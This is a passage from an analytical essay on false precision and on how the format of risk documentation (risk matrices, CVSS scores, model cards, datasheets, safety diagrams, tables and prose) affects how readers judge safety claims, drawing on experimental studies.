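A category can be falsely precise even though it has no decimal places. A risk matrix is a grid of probability against severity in which each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. The risk heatmaps in some AI documentation have the same layout. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that there was little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and analysed their mathematics.

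Suppose that risk is probability multiplied by severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a matrix splits each scale at 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard high if it is high on both scales, low if it is low on both, and medium otherwise. Severe events are often rarer than mild ones, so suppose also that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Rating |
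|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard B has the greatest risk and the lowest rating. Every hazard on this line rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard would therefore do worse than one who chose at random.

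A better matrix reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, explains why. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut across cells. Cox therefore set only three mild conditions, one of which is that every hazard in a red (top-priority) cell must be riskier than every hazard in a green (bottom-priority) one. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three conditions, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red, and the rest yellow.

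Even this matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If each axis has three equal bands, a hazard with the maximum severity and a probability of 0.30 is green, with a risk of 0.30. A hazard at 0.35 on both scales is yellow, though its risk is only 0.12. This is a problem for AI safety cases, where the most serious claims often concern severe but unlikely harms.

Risk matrices in use are often worse than Cox's. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, describes a review of 30 papers that each recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. Most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, and some red cells represented less risk than yellow ones.

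It is less clear how often the errors affect decisions. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion. More severe infections tended to be rarer (a correlation of −0.81), as in Cox's problem case, but no infection rated medium had a lower calculated risk than one rated low. They found such reversals only after adding hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers advise organisations to keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than determine them.

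Their benchmark was itself partly a judgement. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein–Barr virus a severity of 100. Because Epstein–Barr was so much more frequent among donors, its calculated risk was 900 times that of HIV. A different severity scale could have reversed the order, so the test compares the matrix with another set of assumptions rather than a known right answer.

Readers can also misjudge the distance between categories. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants compared flood risks described in short texts or in matrices where each step represented a roughly fivefold rise in likelihood. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.2 for those who read plain text, a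 difference that chance could explain. The second experiment varied the labels. With steps labelled 1 to 5, the average score was again 7.6, but with the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, it was 10.4. Labels that showed the real size of the steps helped readers far more than using a matrix instead of text did. The experiments did not test whether people could spot a wrong rating.

Scoring systems for software flaws have a related problem in that experts choose different categories for the same flaw. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst answers multiple-choice questions, and a formula converts the answers into a severity score from 0.0 to 10.0. Under version 3.1, a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet to take full control of a system can score 9.8, or "critical". If the analyst decides that a victim must click on something for the attack to work,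 the score drops to 8.8, or "high".

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Disagreement on this scale means that many of the scores must be wrong, although the decimal place makes them look precise. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

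### How readers interpret numbers, equations and words

False precision does most damage if readers treat exactness as a sign of quality, and several experiments suggest that they do. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is more confident. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that consumers think an estimate is more accurate when it is given in finer units, even if the quantity is the same. The effect disappeared when consumers had reason to doubt that the speaker was cooperative. A suspicious reviewer may therefore be less impressed by precision than an ordinary reader, though neither paper tested people whose job was to find flaws.

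Mathematics can impress readers even when it is meaningless. For *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He gave one of the abstracts an extra sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation. People with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show the effect.

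Eriksson's result is close to Graydon and Holloway's fear that a calculated confidence value would earn more trust than an equally untested judgement in words. However, Eriksson's participants read only abstracts, had no access to the evidence and were not looking for errors. The experiment shows that irrelevant mathematics can raise a general impression of quality, but it did not measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for reviewers of safety claims.

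Replacing numbers with words causes a different problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the probability terms in its reports, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that they understood such terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Definitions alone may not solve this. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), earlier work by Budescu and others found that interpretations could vary hugely even among people given guidelines on what the terms meant. In the 2014 study, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

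AI developers use similar vocabulary. When Anthropic's risk report calls it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment has gone unnoticed, one reader may take that to mean a 10% chance and another a 0.1% chance. They could disagree about whether to release the model without realising they had read the claim differently.

### When an exact figure is justified

Making every figure vague is a poor remedy for false precision, because rounding can remove real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the probabilities into broad bands, like those that intelligence analysts express in words, the forecasts became consistently less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short-term questions or a particular scoring rule.

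Human judgement can therefore support finer distinctions than "likely" and "very likely", even on messy political questions. But the researchers could measure how much accuracy each digit added because every forecast concerned an event that either happened or did not by a set date. Safety cases usually lack such a test, and nobody has scored a reviewer's 95% confidence in a hazard analysis against hundreds of known outcomes. Until someone does, the tournament is a reason to collect such records, but it doesn't justify trusting the 95%.

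*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Fear of losing readers' trust is therefore a weak reason for developers to leave out a range. The experiments measured trust, so they do not show whether a range helps readers judge a claim correctly.

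An exact count is always justified if someone did the counting. "496 of 500" is better than "99.2%" because a reviewer can calculate a confidence interval from it, and far better than "very high", which could also describe 450 of 500. An exact rate is justified as a prediction when the interval around it is narrow enough to support the last digit and the test cases resemble those the claim is about. 500 requests can support a prediction of "about 99%", but nothing more precise. To estimate a rate near 99.2% to within a tenth of a percentage point either way, the developer would need roughly 30,000 independent requests.

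A probability based on judgement should have no more digits than the judge's record on similar questions can justify. Without such a record, it is more honest to give a range and the reasons that would move the judge towards either end. A calculated confidence value for a whole safety case can still help reviewers find the weakest branch, provided they vary the inputs and check whether the same branch is still the weakest.

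For the refusal test, the developer could replace "99.2%" in the result field with "496 of 500 refused; 95% interval 98.0% to 99.8% for single requests like these; long conversations not tested". This is one line longer, but a reviewer who reads it knows to ask about long conversations.

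## Experiments with AI risk documentation

In experiments with AI risk documents, most readers preferred the structured versions, and many wrote better arguments after reading them. It is much less clear that they judged the AI systems more accurately, because most of the tasks had no right answer.

### Ratings of a structured risk report

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card, because few model cards discuss risks in original wording. Given a description of a model, the tool retrieves risk sections from the cards of similar models, along with reports of real incidents. A language model then rewrites this material in a fixed form. Each risk description starts with a verb, as in "violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data", and has a category from a published list. The resulting report shows which uses of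 the model each risk affects and how to reduce it. Risks that affect more uses, or that have already caused harm, rank higher.

In the first of two user studies, 50 AI developers compared RiskRAG reports with the risk text from models' original cards. The models were two text generators, and the proposed use was a chatbot to help screen job applicants. Each developer read one document and wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model, including its risks and how to deal with them. The developer rated that document, then read and rated a document of the other kind about the other model. These are the average ratings for four of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

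| The document... | RiskRAG report | Original card | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers a wide range of risks | 4.46 | 3.40 | Yes |
| offers clear strategies to reduce risks | 4.08 | 3.08 | Yes |
| explains risks in a way that is easy to understand | 4.17 | 3.75 | No |
| is relevant to the task | 4.27 | 4.04 | No |

Overall, 74% of the developers preferred the RiskRAG report. Its largest leads were on content, since it listed more risks and remedies. On presentation, developers rated it significantly clearer and more concise, but its lead on ease of understanding could have been due to chance.

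The developers also rated the RiskRAG report as significantly more reliable. They may have been right, but the task gave them no way to check the report, so they could judge it only by how it read. In one case, the tool wrongly warned that a model might create misleading images, when the model could only take images as input and produce text. In a test of the tool's retrieval stage, only about 20% of the risks it found matched a risk in the model's own card. Rao and colleagues plausibly argue that the cards were incomplete and that most of the extra risks were relevant. But they could not recruit enough experts for a large independent check, and relied on their own ratings of eight models.

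The study measured opinions of the documents but did not score the emails. Scores would have revealed little about judgement, because the instructions told everyone to ask for approval and gave developers no way to say that the model was unfit to screen job applicants.

### Choosing between two models

In the second study, Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 user interface designers and 37 media professionals to choose models for a media company. In one task they picked a model to describe photographs for web pages, and in the other they picked one to transcribe speech for subtitles.

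Participants first chose between two models from short descriptions and explained their choice. They then read about a real incident, such as a transcription system inventing violent language during pauses in speech, along with risk documents for both models. They could then change their choice, and had to explain it again. Each participant did two of these tasks, one with RiskRAG reports and one with the original cards. Three of the researchers counted the risks and remedies in each final explanation and graded its argument from 1 to 5. Their counts and grades agreed closely, but the paper does not mention hiding from them which document a participant had read.

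| Group | Risks named | Remedies proposed | Quality of argument | Preferred RiskRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | More with RiskRAG (p = 0.041) | More with RiskRAG (p = 0.021) | Higher with RiskRAG (p = 0.011) | 58% |
| Designers | More with RiskRAG (p = 0.016) | No significant difference | Higher with RiskRAG (p = 0.001) | 63% |
| Media professionals | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | 70% |

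The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the documents were equally good. With nine comparisons, at least one low p-value is more likely to occur by chance than with a single comparison. A strict correction for this would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the designers' quality of argument would still show a significant difference. Even so, explanations were better on average with RiskRAG in all three groups.

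How much participants liked the RiskRAG report was a poor guide to how much it helped them. Media professionals liked it most but showed no significant gain, while developers liked it least and gained on all three measures. Several participants praised its heatmap for letting them spot the main risks quickly, but a heatmap, like a risk matrix, can rank risks in the wrong order.

The improvement may have little to do with format. The RiskRAG reports contained different material from the original cards, including remedies matched to each risk. People who read about more risks can name more of them, and would probably have done so even if the risks had been described in plain prose. To separate the effects of content and format, the researchers would have needed a third document with RiskRAG's content in ordinary paragraphs.

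A better explanation does not imply a better decision either. Rao and colleagues wanted to study how people deliberate, so they picked pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, where neither was the right choice. More developers and designers changed their choice after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading the original cards (82% against 76% of developers, and 70% against 62% of designers). These gaps amount to two or three people in each group, and switching between two equally good models does not make a decision better or worse.

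Participants also rated how confident they were that they could choose the best model. Among developers and media professionals, confidence fell significantly between the first choice and the second, whichever document they read. Rao and colleagues report a larger fall with RiskRAG and link it to more cautious reasoning, but their statistics do not support the claim of a larger fall. An interaction test measures whether the change in confidence differed between the two documents. Its result had to exceed about 4.1 to be significant, and it was 0.59 for developers, 1.06 for designers and 2.03 for media professionals.

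Even the general fall in confidence is hard to attribute to the documents, because everyone read about the incident at the same stage. A story about a system inventing violent language might unsettle people whatever they read next. Some loss of confidence was arguably appropriate because the models were so similar, but the study could not distinguish justified from unjustified doubt.

Participants' comments suggest that format affects how much readers trust a developer. One said an original card gave the impression that it was "hiding information about its risks". Another called the card "shallow and plain" and said it gave people no motivation to read it. Readers are better off if a polished report removes this suspicion by supplying the missing information, but worse off if it does so by looking thorough. These studies cannot distinguish the two.

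### Similar content in two formats

An experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of format. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a compact card describing an AI system's purpose, data, benefits and risks. Short phrases replace paragraphs, each risk sits beside its remedies, and grids of filled boxes show whom it affects. For comparison, they wrote a conventional impact assessment report covering the same topics in more descriptive prose.

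The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population in age, sex and race. They considered two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each person used the card for one system and the report for the other, in varying order.

After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They agreed on 85% of the grades and settled the rest by discussion.

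| Group | Email grade (report / card) | Arguments per email (report / card) | Time (report / card) | Preferred card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 / 3.53 | 2.61 / 3.53 | 7 min 40 s / 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 / 3.59 | 2.95 / 3.26 | 9 min 55 s / 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 / 2.92 | 1.57 / 2.34 | 6 min 34 s / 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card had large effects. It raised the average grade in every group by at least one point, which is about one standard deviation, and participants finished sooner. Compliance experts gave only about a tenth more arguments with the card, but their average grade rose by 1.28 points, so the improvement did not come only from listing more arguments. Participants' self-rated expertise made no significant difference to their grades.

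This is the best evidence from AI documentation that presentation alone can change what readers produce. It cannot show which feature was responsible, because the card was shorter, more visual and arranged differently. Participants also spent only five to ten minutes on each task, including the writing, which clearly favors a short document. A safety reviewer with several days might get as much or more from the longer report.

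The grades measured how well people argued. To earn a 4, an email needed a clear recommendation, a detailed account of the system's use, more than two relevant risks and more than two practical remedies. A participant could take most of the risks and remedies from the card. An email that repeated an ineffective remedy from the card could still have received a high grade.

The grading guide left room for criticism. In its example of a top-scoring email, the writer rejects the face-recognition checkout and argues that keeping software up to date is not enough to protect such sensitive data. The writer found a remedy in the document and explained why it was inadequate, as a reviewer of safety claims should. Bogucka and colleagues do not report how many emails challenged the document in this way, or whether one format produced more of them. They let participants decide for or against each system,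 so there was no correct verdict to compare those decisions with.

Some readers thought the card gave too little detail. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Participants were significantly less likely to prefer the card if they argued against a system rather than for it, or if they knew more about AI. Perhaps people who intend to object want more detail, although the correlation could have other causes.

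The length of documentation can also affect trust. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and others, in which non-experts found a long model card harder to understand than a short one, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Readers may take length as a sign of care, in which case a developer could gain trust by adding pages.

### Model cards that readers can test

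Readers of a model card usually have to accept the developer's figures. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tried letting readers run the model themselves. Their example model labelled sentences as positive or negative. A reader could type in a new sentence, upload other data or define a group of sentences, such as those that mention a particular race, and the card showed how well the model performed on them. It also displayed a warning when a group was too small to give a reliable result.

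Being able to test the model gives readers of model cards some of the advantage that code reviewers have. Someone who doubts that the model handles sarcasm can write ten sarcastic sentences and check its output. Ten sentences are too few to establish an error rate, but a single failure can disprove a claim that the model never makes that kind of mistake.

Crisan and colleagues first interviewed ten experts, using mock-ups of the interactive card and of two static documents. All ten doubted that non-experts would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. One expert initially thought the model did well on a certain group of sentences, but reconsidered after seeing from the displayed sample size how few sentences there were. The experts were just as critical of prose. Many objected when the standard card described the training data as "fairly neutral", and one asked what the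 phrase meant.

The researchers then built a working version and showed it to 20 analysts with no formal training in machine learning. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained that it contained too much information. Everyone saw the standard card before the demonstration of the interactive one, so they already knew something about the model when they saw the new format. Crisan and colleagues hoped that the interactive card would encourage "productive skepticism", but they recorded the analysts' impressions in interviews and did not score how well anyone judged the model.

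### Noticing planted problems

An older experiment comes closer to measuring review accuracy because the researcher planted problems for participants to find. It concerned datasheets, which *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed as standard documents to accompany the data used to train AI models. A datasheet contains answers to a fixed list of questions on topics such as the data's purpose, contents and recommended uses.

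In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers, some of them students, a fictional jewellery chain's plan for software that would detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs of faces and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd deliberately skewed the photographs, so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed people who appeared male. The other problems Boyd planted were the privacy of the people in the photographs, the privacy of shoppers, and the injustice of punishing people for crimes they had not committed.

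Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured might not have agreed to their publication. It did not mention the problems with the shops' plan.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The groups were so small that, if datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. Boyd ran the study in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

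Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, and each of these issues concerned something it discussed, either consent or the make-up of the data. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a candid document may help readers notice the problems it discloses. An engineer with a datasheet that hid the imbalance might have done no better than one without a datasheet, or even worse.

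Two engineers' reactions show that the same document can both raise doubts and reassure. One read most of the datasheet dismissively, joking that much of it did not matter for the task, until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people pictured. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The standardised field exposed an omission, as the theory predicts, because the datasheet's author answered it honestly.

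The datasheet's existence partly reassured the other engineer, who took it as a sign that someone had already discussed concerns about the data. Critics of structured documents fear this effect. It did little harm in this case because the engineer still read the datasheet closely and spent more time examining ethical issues than anyone else in the study, though a busier reader might have felt reassured and not read further.

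Asking engineers directly worked at least as well as giving them a datasheet. In interviews afterwards, Boyd asked the engineers about limitations and then about ethical or legal problems. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one such problem, as had ten of the 11 with a datasheet. The remaining engineer had never opened the datasheet. An organisation that wants engineers to think about ethics could get much of the benefit by asking them to, with almost no effort.

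Boyd's counts are similar to hit rates, but no engineer worked on a sound project with well-chosen data, so there is no false-alarm rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether datasheets improved the engineers' judgement or just made them more suspicious.

None of these experiments planted false or unsupported claims in the documents, though that is the most direct way to find out whether structure helps reviewers or misleads them. One simple test would use errors like RiskRAG's mistaken warning about misleading images. Researchers could leave such errors in some reports and correct them in others, present both versions as structured cards and as prose, and count how often readers objected to the false and true entries.

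Such an experiment would not need many more people than these studies recruited. If readers of prose caught half of the false claims and readers of cards caught 70%, an experiment with one false claim per reader would need about 93 readers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bogucka and colleagues had 235 participants, each of whom read a document in both formats.

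## Experiments with safety diagrams, tables and prose

Safety and security engineers have run experiments using questions with right answers, an advantage over most experiments on AI documentation. Researchers gave readers similar information as prose, a table or a diagram, then marked their answers. Most tasks involved looking up a fact or tracing how one item relates to another. Very few required readers to judge whether something was safe enough, and none of the experiments with marked answers used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

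### Finding requirements in a safety standard

Safety standards can run to hundreds of pages, and an engineer who misreads one may skip a required test. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (De la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) tested whether diagrams make the requirements easier to find. The 16 participants were third-year computing students in Madrid. The study used two standards, one for aircraft software and one for railway software. Each student read a two-page excerpt from one standard and diagrams of an excerpt from the other. The diagrams were object diagrams in UML (a general diagram language for software), which show individual items as boxes joined by lines. After a training session, the students answered seven questions on each excerpt. A perfect set of answers named 11 requirements.

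The researchers scored the answers with the F-measure, which combines two proportions:

Precision = correct items listed ÷ all items listed

Recall = correct items listed ÷ all correct items

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall works like a hit rate. Precision falls when a reader lists wrong items, but it differs from a false-alarm rate because its formula does not include the wrong items that the reader correctly left out.

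Suppose there are 11 correct items and one student lists ten items, eight of them correct. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.73 and the F-measure is 0.76. Another student lists 18 items, including all 11 correct ones. Precision is 0.61 and recall is 1.00. The F-measure is again 0.76, although a safety manager would probably prefer the second student, who missed nothing.

The average F-measure was 17% higher with diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). An experiment that tests 16 people both ways has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so diagrams could have a useful benefit that this experiment was too small to confirm.

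De la Vara and colleagues also calculated efficiency, which is the F-measure divided by the minutes taken, times 100. Efficiency was 15% higher with diagrams, but the difference was again not significant. Students took only 3% longer with text, so most of the gain came from better answers. In an earlier pilot, efficiency was 24% lower with diagrams. The researchers suspect that the pilot's design was flawed, and they adjusted it before the main experiment. Still, two small experiments with opposite results are weak support for either format.

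Efficiency is also a poor target for safety work. A reader who scores 0.50 in ten minutes has an efficiency of 5.0, while one who scores 0.90 in 25 minutes has only 3.6.

Text seemed to work better than diagrams for showing when a requirement applies. This matters for safety claims, which depend on conditions such as "with its safeguards on". But de la Vara and colleagues had not set out to test this and only noticed the pattern when they looked more closely at the results. They suggest trying a mixture of diagrams and tables. None of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand how concepts were related, but seven disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand.

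### Tracing risks through tables and diagrams

Tables did clearly better than diagrams in a larger set of experiments on security risks. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2017) compared tables based on a US government template with diagrams in CORAS, a notation that uses icons for threats, vulnerabilities, incidents and assets, and lines to show how one leads to another. Researchers from SINTEF, the Norwegian institute that designed CORAS, drew the diagrams and reviewed the questions, so bad drawing probably does not explain the diagrams' worse results.

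In the first study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used one format. In the second, 83 students and recent graduates in Italy used a table for one scenario and a diagram for the other. The scenarios were a healthcare network and an online bank. Participants watched a ten-minute presentation and then had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions on each scenario they received. One question asked for the most severe consequence for data confidentiality that a cyber criminal or hacker could cause.

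Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, then ran a similar online experiment with 61 professionals, who averaged more than nine years of work experience. They added another diagram that replaced the CORAS icons with plain boxes labelled "threat", "asset" and so on. The table gives average precision, then average recall.

| Readers | Table | Labelled diagram | Icon diagram |
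|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | 0.86 / 0.89 | – | 0.80 / 0.73 |
| 83 students and graduates | 0.92 / 0.88 | – | 0.82 / 0.68 |
| 61 professionals | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.62 |

The gap between tables and icon diagrams was statistically significant in all three rows, and in each row it was larger for recall than for precision. In the second student study, table readers found 88% of the items that belonged in their answers, while diagram readers found 68%. A manager who overlooks a fifth more of the relevant vulnerabilities or treatments could easily approve the wrong safeguards. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiments did not compare speed.

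This surprised the researchers, some of whom had helped to invent a well-known graphical method. The psychological theory of cognitive fit predicts that people solve problems better when the format matches the task, and diagrams show relationships directly. Labunets and colleagues therefore graded each question by the number of clues it contained and the number of relationships and comparisons it required readers to work through. Readers scored higher with tables on both simple and complex questions. In the second study, the average F-measure on complex questions was 0.89 with tables and 0.73 with diagrams.

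Their explanation is that a table row also shows relationships. Each row of the risk table described one complete attack, from the threat through the vulnerability to the asset and the consequence. To find the worst consequence a cyber criminal could cause, a reader could pick out the rows that began with "cyber criminal" and compare one column. In the diagram, the cyber criminal appeared once, and the reader had to follow every line that branched from the icon. The reader could easily follow one branch to its end and forget another.

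The table's drawback is that it repeats information. A small extract that Labunets and colleagues print has four rows for the cyber criminal, where the diagram needs one icon. They doubt that the table's advantage would hold in a very large risk assessment, and scores with tables did fall slightly as questions became more complex.

The questions may also have favoured tables, because they used words such as "asset" and "consequence" that were column headings in the table but appeared only as icons in the CORAS diagram. The researchers tested this explanation by giving one group of professionals a labelled diagram, and that group scored between the other two. The labels may have helped, but after correction for multiple comparisons, their lead over icons in recall could have been due to chance. The researchers call labelled diagrams and tables equivalent in precision, treating any gap of up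 to 0.12 as unimportant. A gap of that size would allow 12 more wrong items in every 100 listed.

The professionals' results are weaker still because five of the 12 questions given to the diagram groups mistakenly used terms from the table. Labunets and colleagues dropped these questions for everyone, but diagram readers had already lost time and confidence on them. The student experiments did not have this fault and are the better evidence that tables work better than icons.

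Readers do not always prefer the format that works best for them. In earlier experiments by members of the same group, students considered visual methods of risk assessment more effective than textual ones, although the two performed about equally well. Labunets and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Sharafi and others in which people understood software requirements equally well from text and diagrams. Participants took considerably longer with the diagrams but still preferred them.

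All of these tests treated the document as correct. If the table had rated a likely attack "rare", a reader who answered "rare" would have received full marks. In the harder questions, readers compared ratings to find the highest or lowest, but did not have to judge whether any rating was justified. For the refusal example, test questions of this kind would include "Who graded the replies?" and "Which assumption does the forecast rest on?", but not "Are 500 requests enough?"

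### Finding faults in a design

*Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which readers had to decide whether a design met a safety requirement. The designs were in SysML, a diagram language for engineered systems. Traceability links record which parts of a design are meant to satisfy each safety requirement. Software follows the links for one requirement and extracts a design slice, a smaller set of diagrams without the irrelevant parts. For a requirement that a valve must close when a sensor detects gas, the slice might contain only the sensor, the valve and the steps between them.

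One of the researchers describes the experiment in a talk, *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015). The team planted faults in the behaviour and structure of a design, then gave one group of master's students the full design and another group the full design with the relevant slices. Students with slices made more correct decisions, were uncertain less often and needed less effort. The paper's abstract and Nejati's slides give the direction of these effects but not their size.

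This measure is closer to review accuracy than any used in the experiments on tables, because the researchers knew which parts of the design were faulty. But both groups worked from diagrams in the same notation, so the experiment did not compare diagrams with prose. The slices helped by reducing how much the students had to read, and a good index to a prose document might do the same.

Slices are also only as good as the links used to build them. The team proved mathematically that if a slice satisfies its requirement, the full design does too. They used case studies and experiments to check the reverse, that a slice always contains enough to show that a sound design is sound. Someone must also draw the links. A case study of control software needed 65 links for 30 requirements, and the modelling as a whole took about 40 hours. The resulting slices left out 70% of the operations in one type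 of diagram and half of the steps in another. When Nejati and colleagues observed real certification projects, they found that links were often missing or hard to identify.

Other experiments suggest that a format directs attention to whatever it displays. According to Labunets and colleagues, Stålhane and Sindre asked people to identify hazards from either structured text or sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between parts of a system. Readers of the text found more hazards involving the system's functions or its users' behaviour, while readers of the diagrams found more in its internal workings. A reviewer who uses only one format may therefore miss hazards that are easier to see in the other.

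More structure was not always better. Hoisl and others compared three ways of describing software tests: lightly structured natural language, a diagram and fully structured text. The tasks included detecting errors in the software models under test. Labunets and colleagues report that participants who used natural language were faster and more accurate than those who used the other two formats. Hoisl and others thought that the diagrams became hard to follow in complex cases and that readers needed special preparation for the fully structured text.

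### How notation might affect the writer

A notation could also change the argument before any reviewer sees it. In the abstract of the 2015 paper on confirmation bias, Hobbs describes an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety case influences how people structure the argument, but the abstract does not give the result. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) later cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. It also gives no data, so the experiment cannot be used here to establish whether notation changes the argument.

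The 2019 paper describes what happened when BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, changed how its engineers wrote safety cases. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases for the same product. Each had a GSN version for the auditors and a version for the company's engineers as a Bayesian network, a diagram used to calculate probabilities. In 2018, the company kept GSN but required its engineers to record every reason they found to doubt the argument, and then try to eliminate each one. The engineers found more than 20 problems that all the earlier safety cases had missed.

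One rule required programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. When asked whether everyone followed the rule, programmers said yes, and a random audit supported this. When asked if they could recall any exceptions, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising and resubmitting code, and that this had worried them for some time.

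The notation was the same in both years, so the new questions are a more plausible cause. But this is one company's account of its own reform, with no comparison group. A fresh search of any kind might have found some of the problems, and Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have caught the examples in the paper. If GSN does encourage bias, the QNX case suggests that a company can reduce it without giving up the diagrams.

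### Safety arguments in words

In theory, diagrams help because they show which evidence supports each claim, but text can show this too. In *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 NASA working paper, Holloway suggested that people who prefer words to pictures may find GSN confusing or unappealing. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, write almost entirely in prose. He then wrote one safety argument in five textual forms. The table applies these forms to the refusal example.

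| Form | The refusal argument |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | The model will refuse nearly all harmful biology requests from the public, because it refused 496 of 500 in testing and those requests resemble real ones. |
| Structured prose | The claim is that the model refuses nearly all such requests. The evidence for this claim is the log of 500 replies. The justification for using this evidence is that the test requests resemble real ones. |
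| Outline | Claim 1: The model refuses nearly all such requests. Justification 1: The test requests resemble real ones. Evidence 1: Log of 500 replies. |
| Proof | 1. The model refused 496 of 500 test requests (log). 2. The test requests resemble real ones (given). 3. The model refuses nearly all such requests (from 1 and 2). |
| Program code | `(claim RefusesNearlyAll (justification RequestsRealistic) (evidence ReplyLog))` |

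The outline and the proof contain the same links as a GSN diagram, and a reader needs to learn few or no symbols. The proof also shows clearly that line 3 fails if line 2 is false. The last form, which imitates the programming language LISP, is compact and suits software, but a human reader has to look up what each short name means.

Holloway's ordinary prose contains a slip. The claim to be shown is that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the other versions have "eliminated" or an equivalent. The claim as worded is true of any system, however dangerous, because every identified hazard has been identified. One slip does not show that prose causes errors, but this one is easy to miss, and an experimenter could plant similar errors in all five forms to see which readers caught them.

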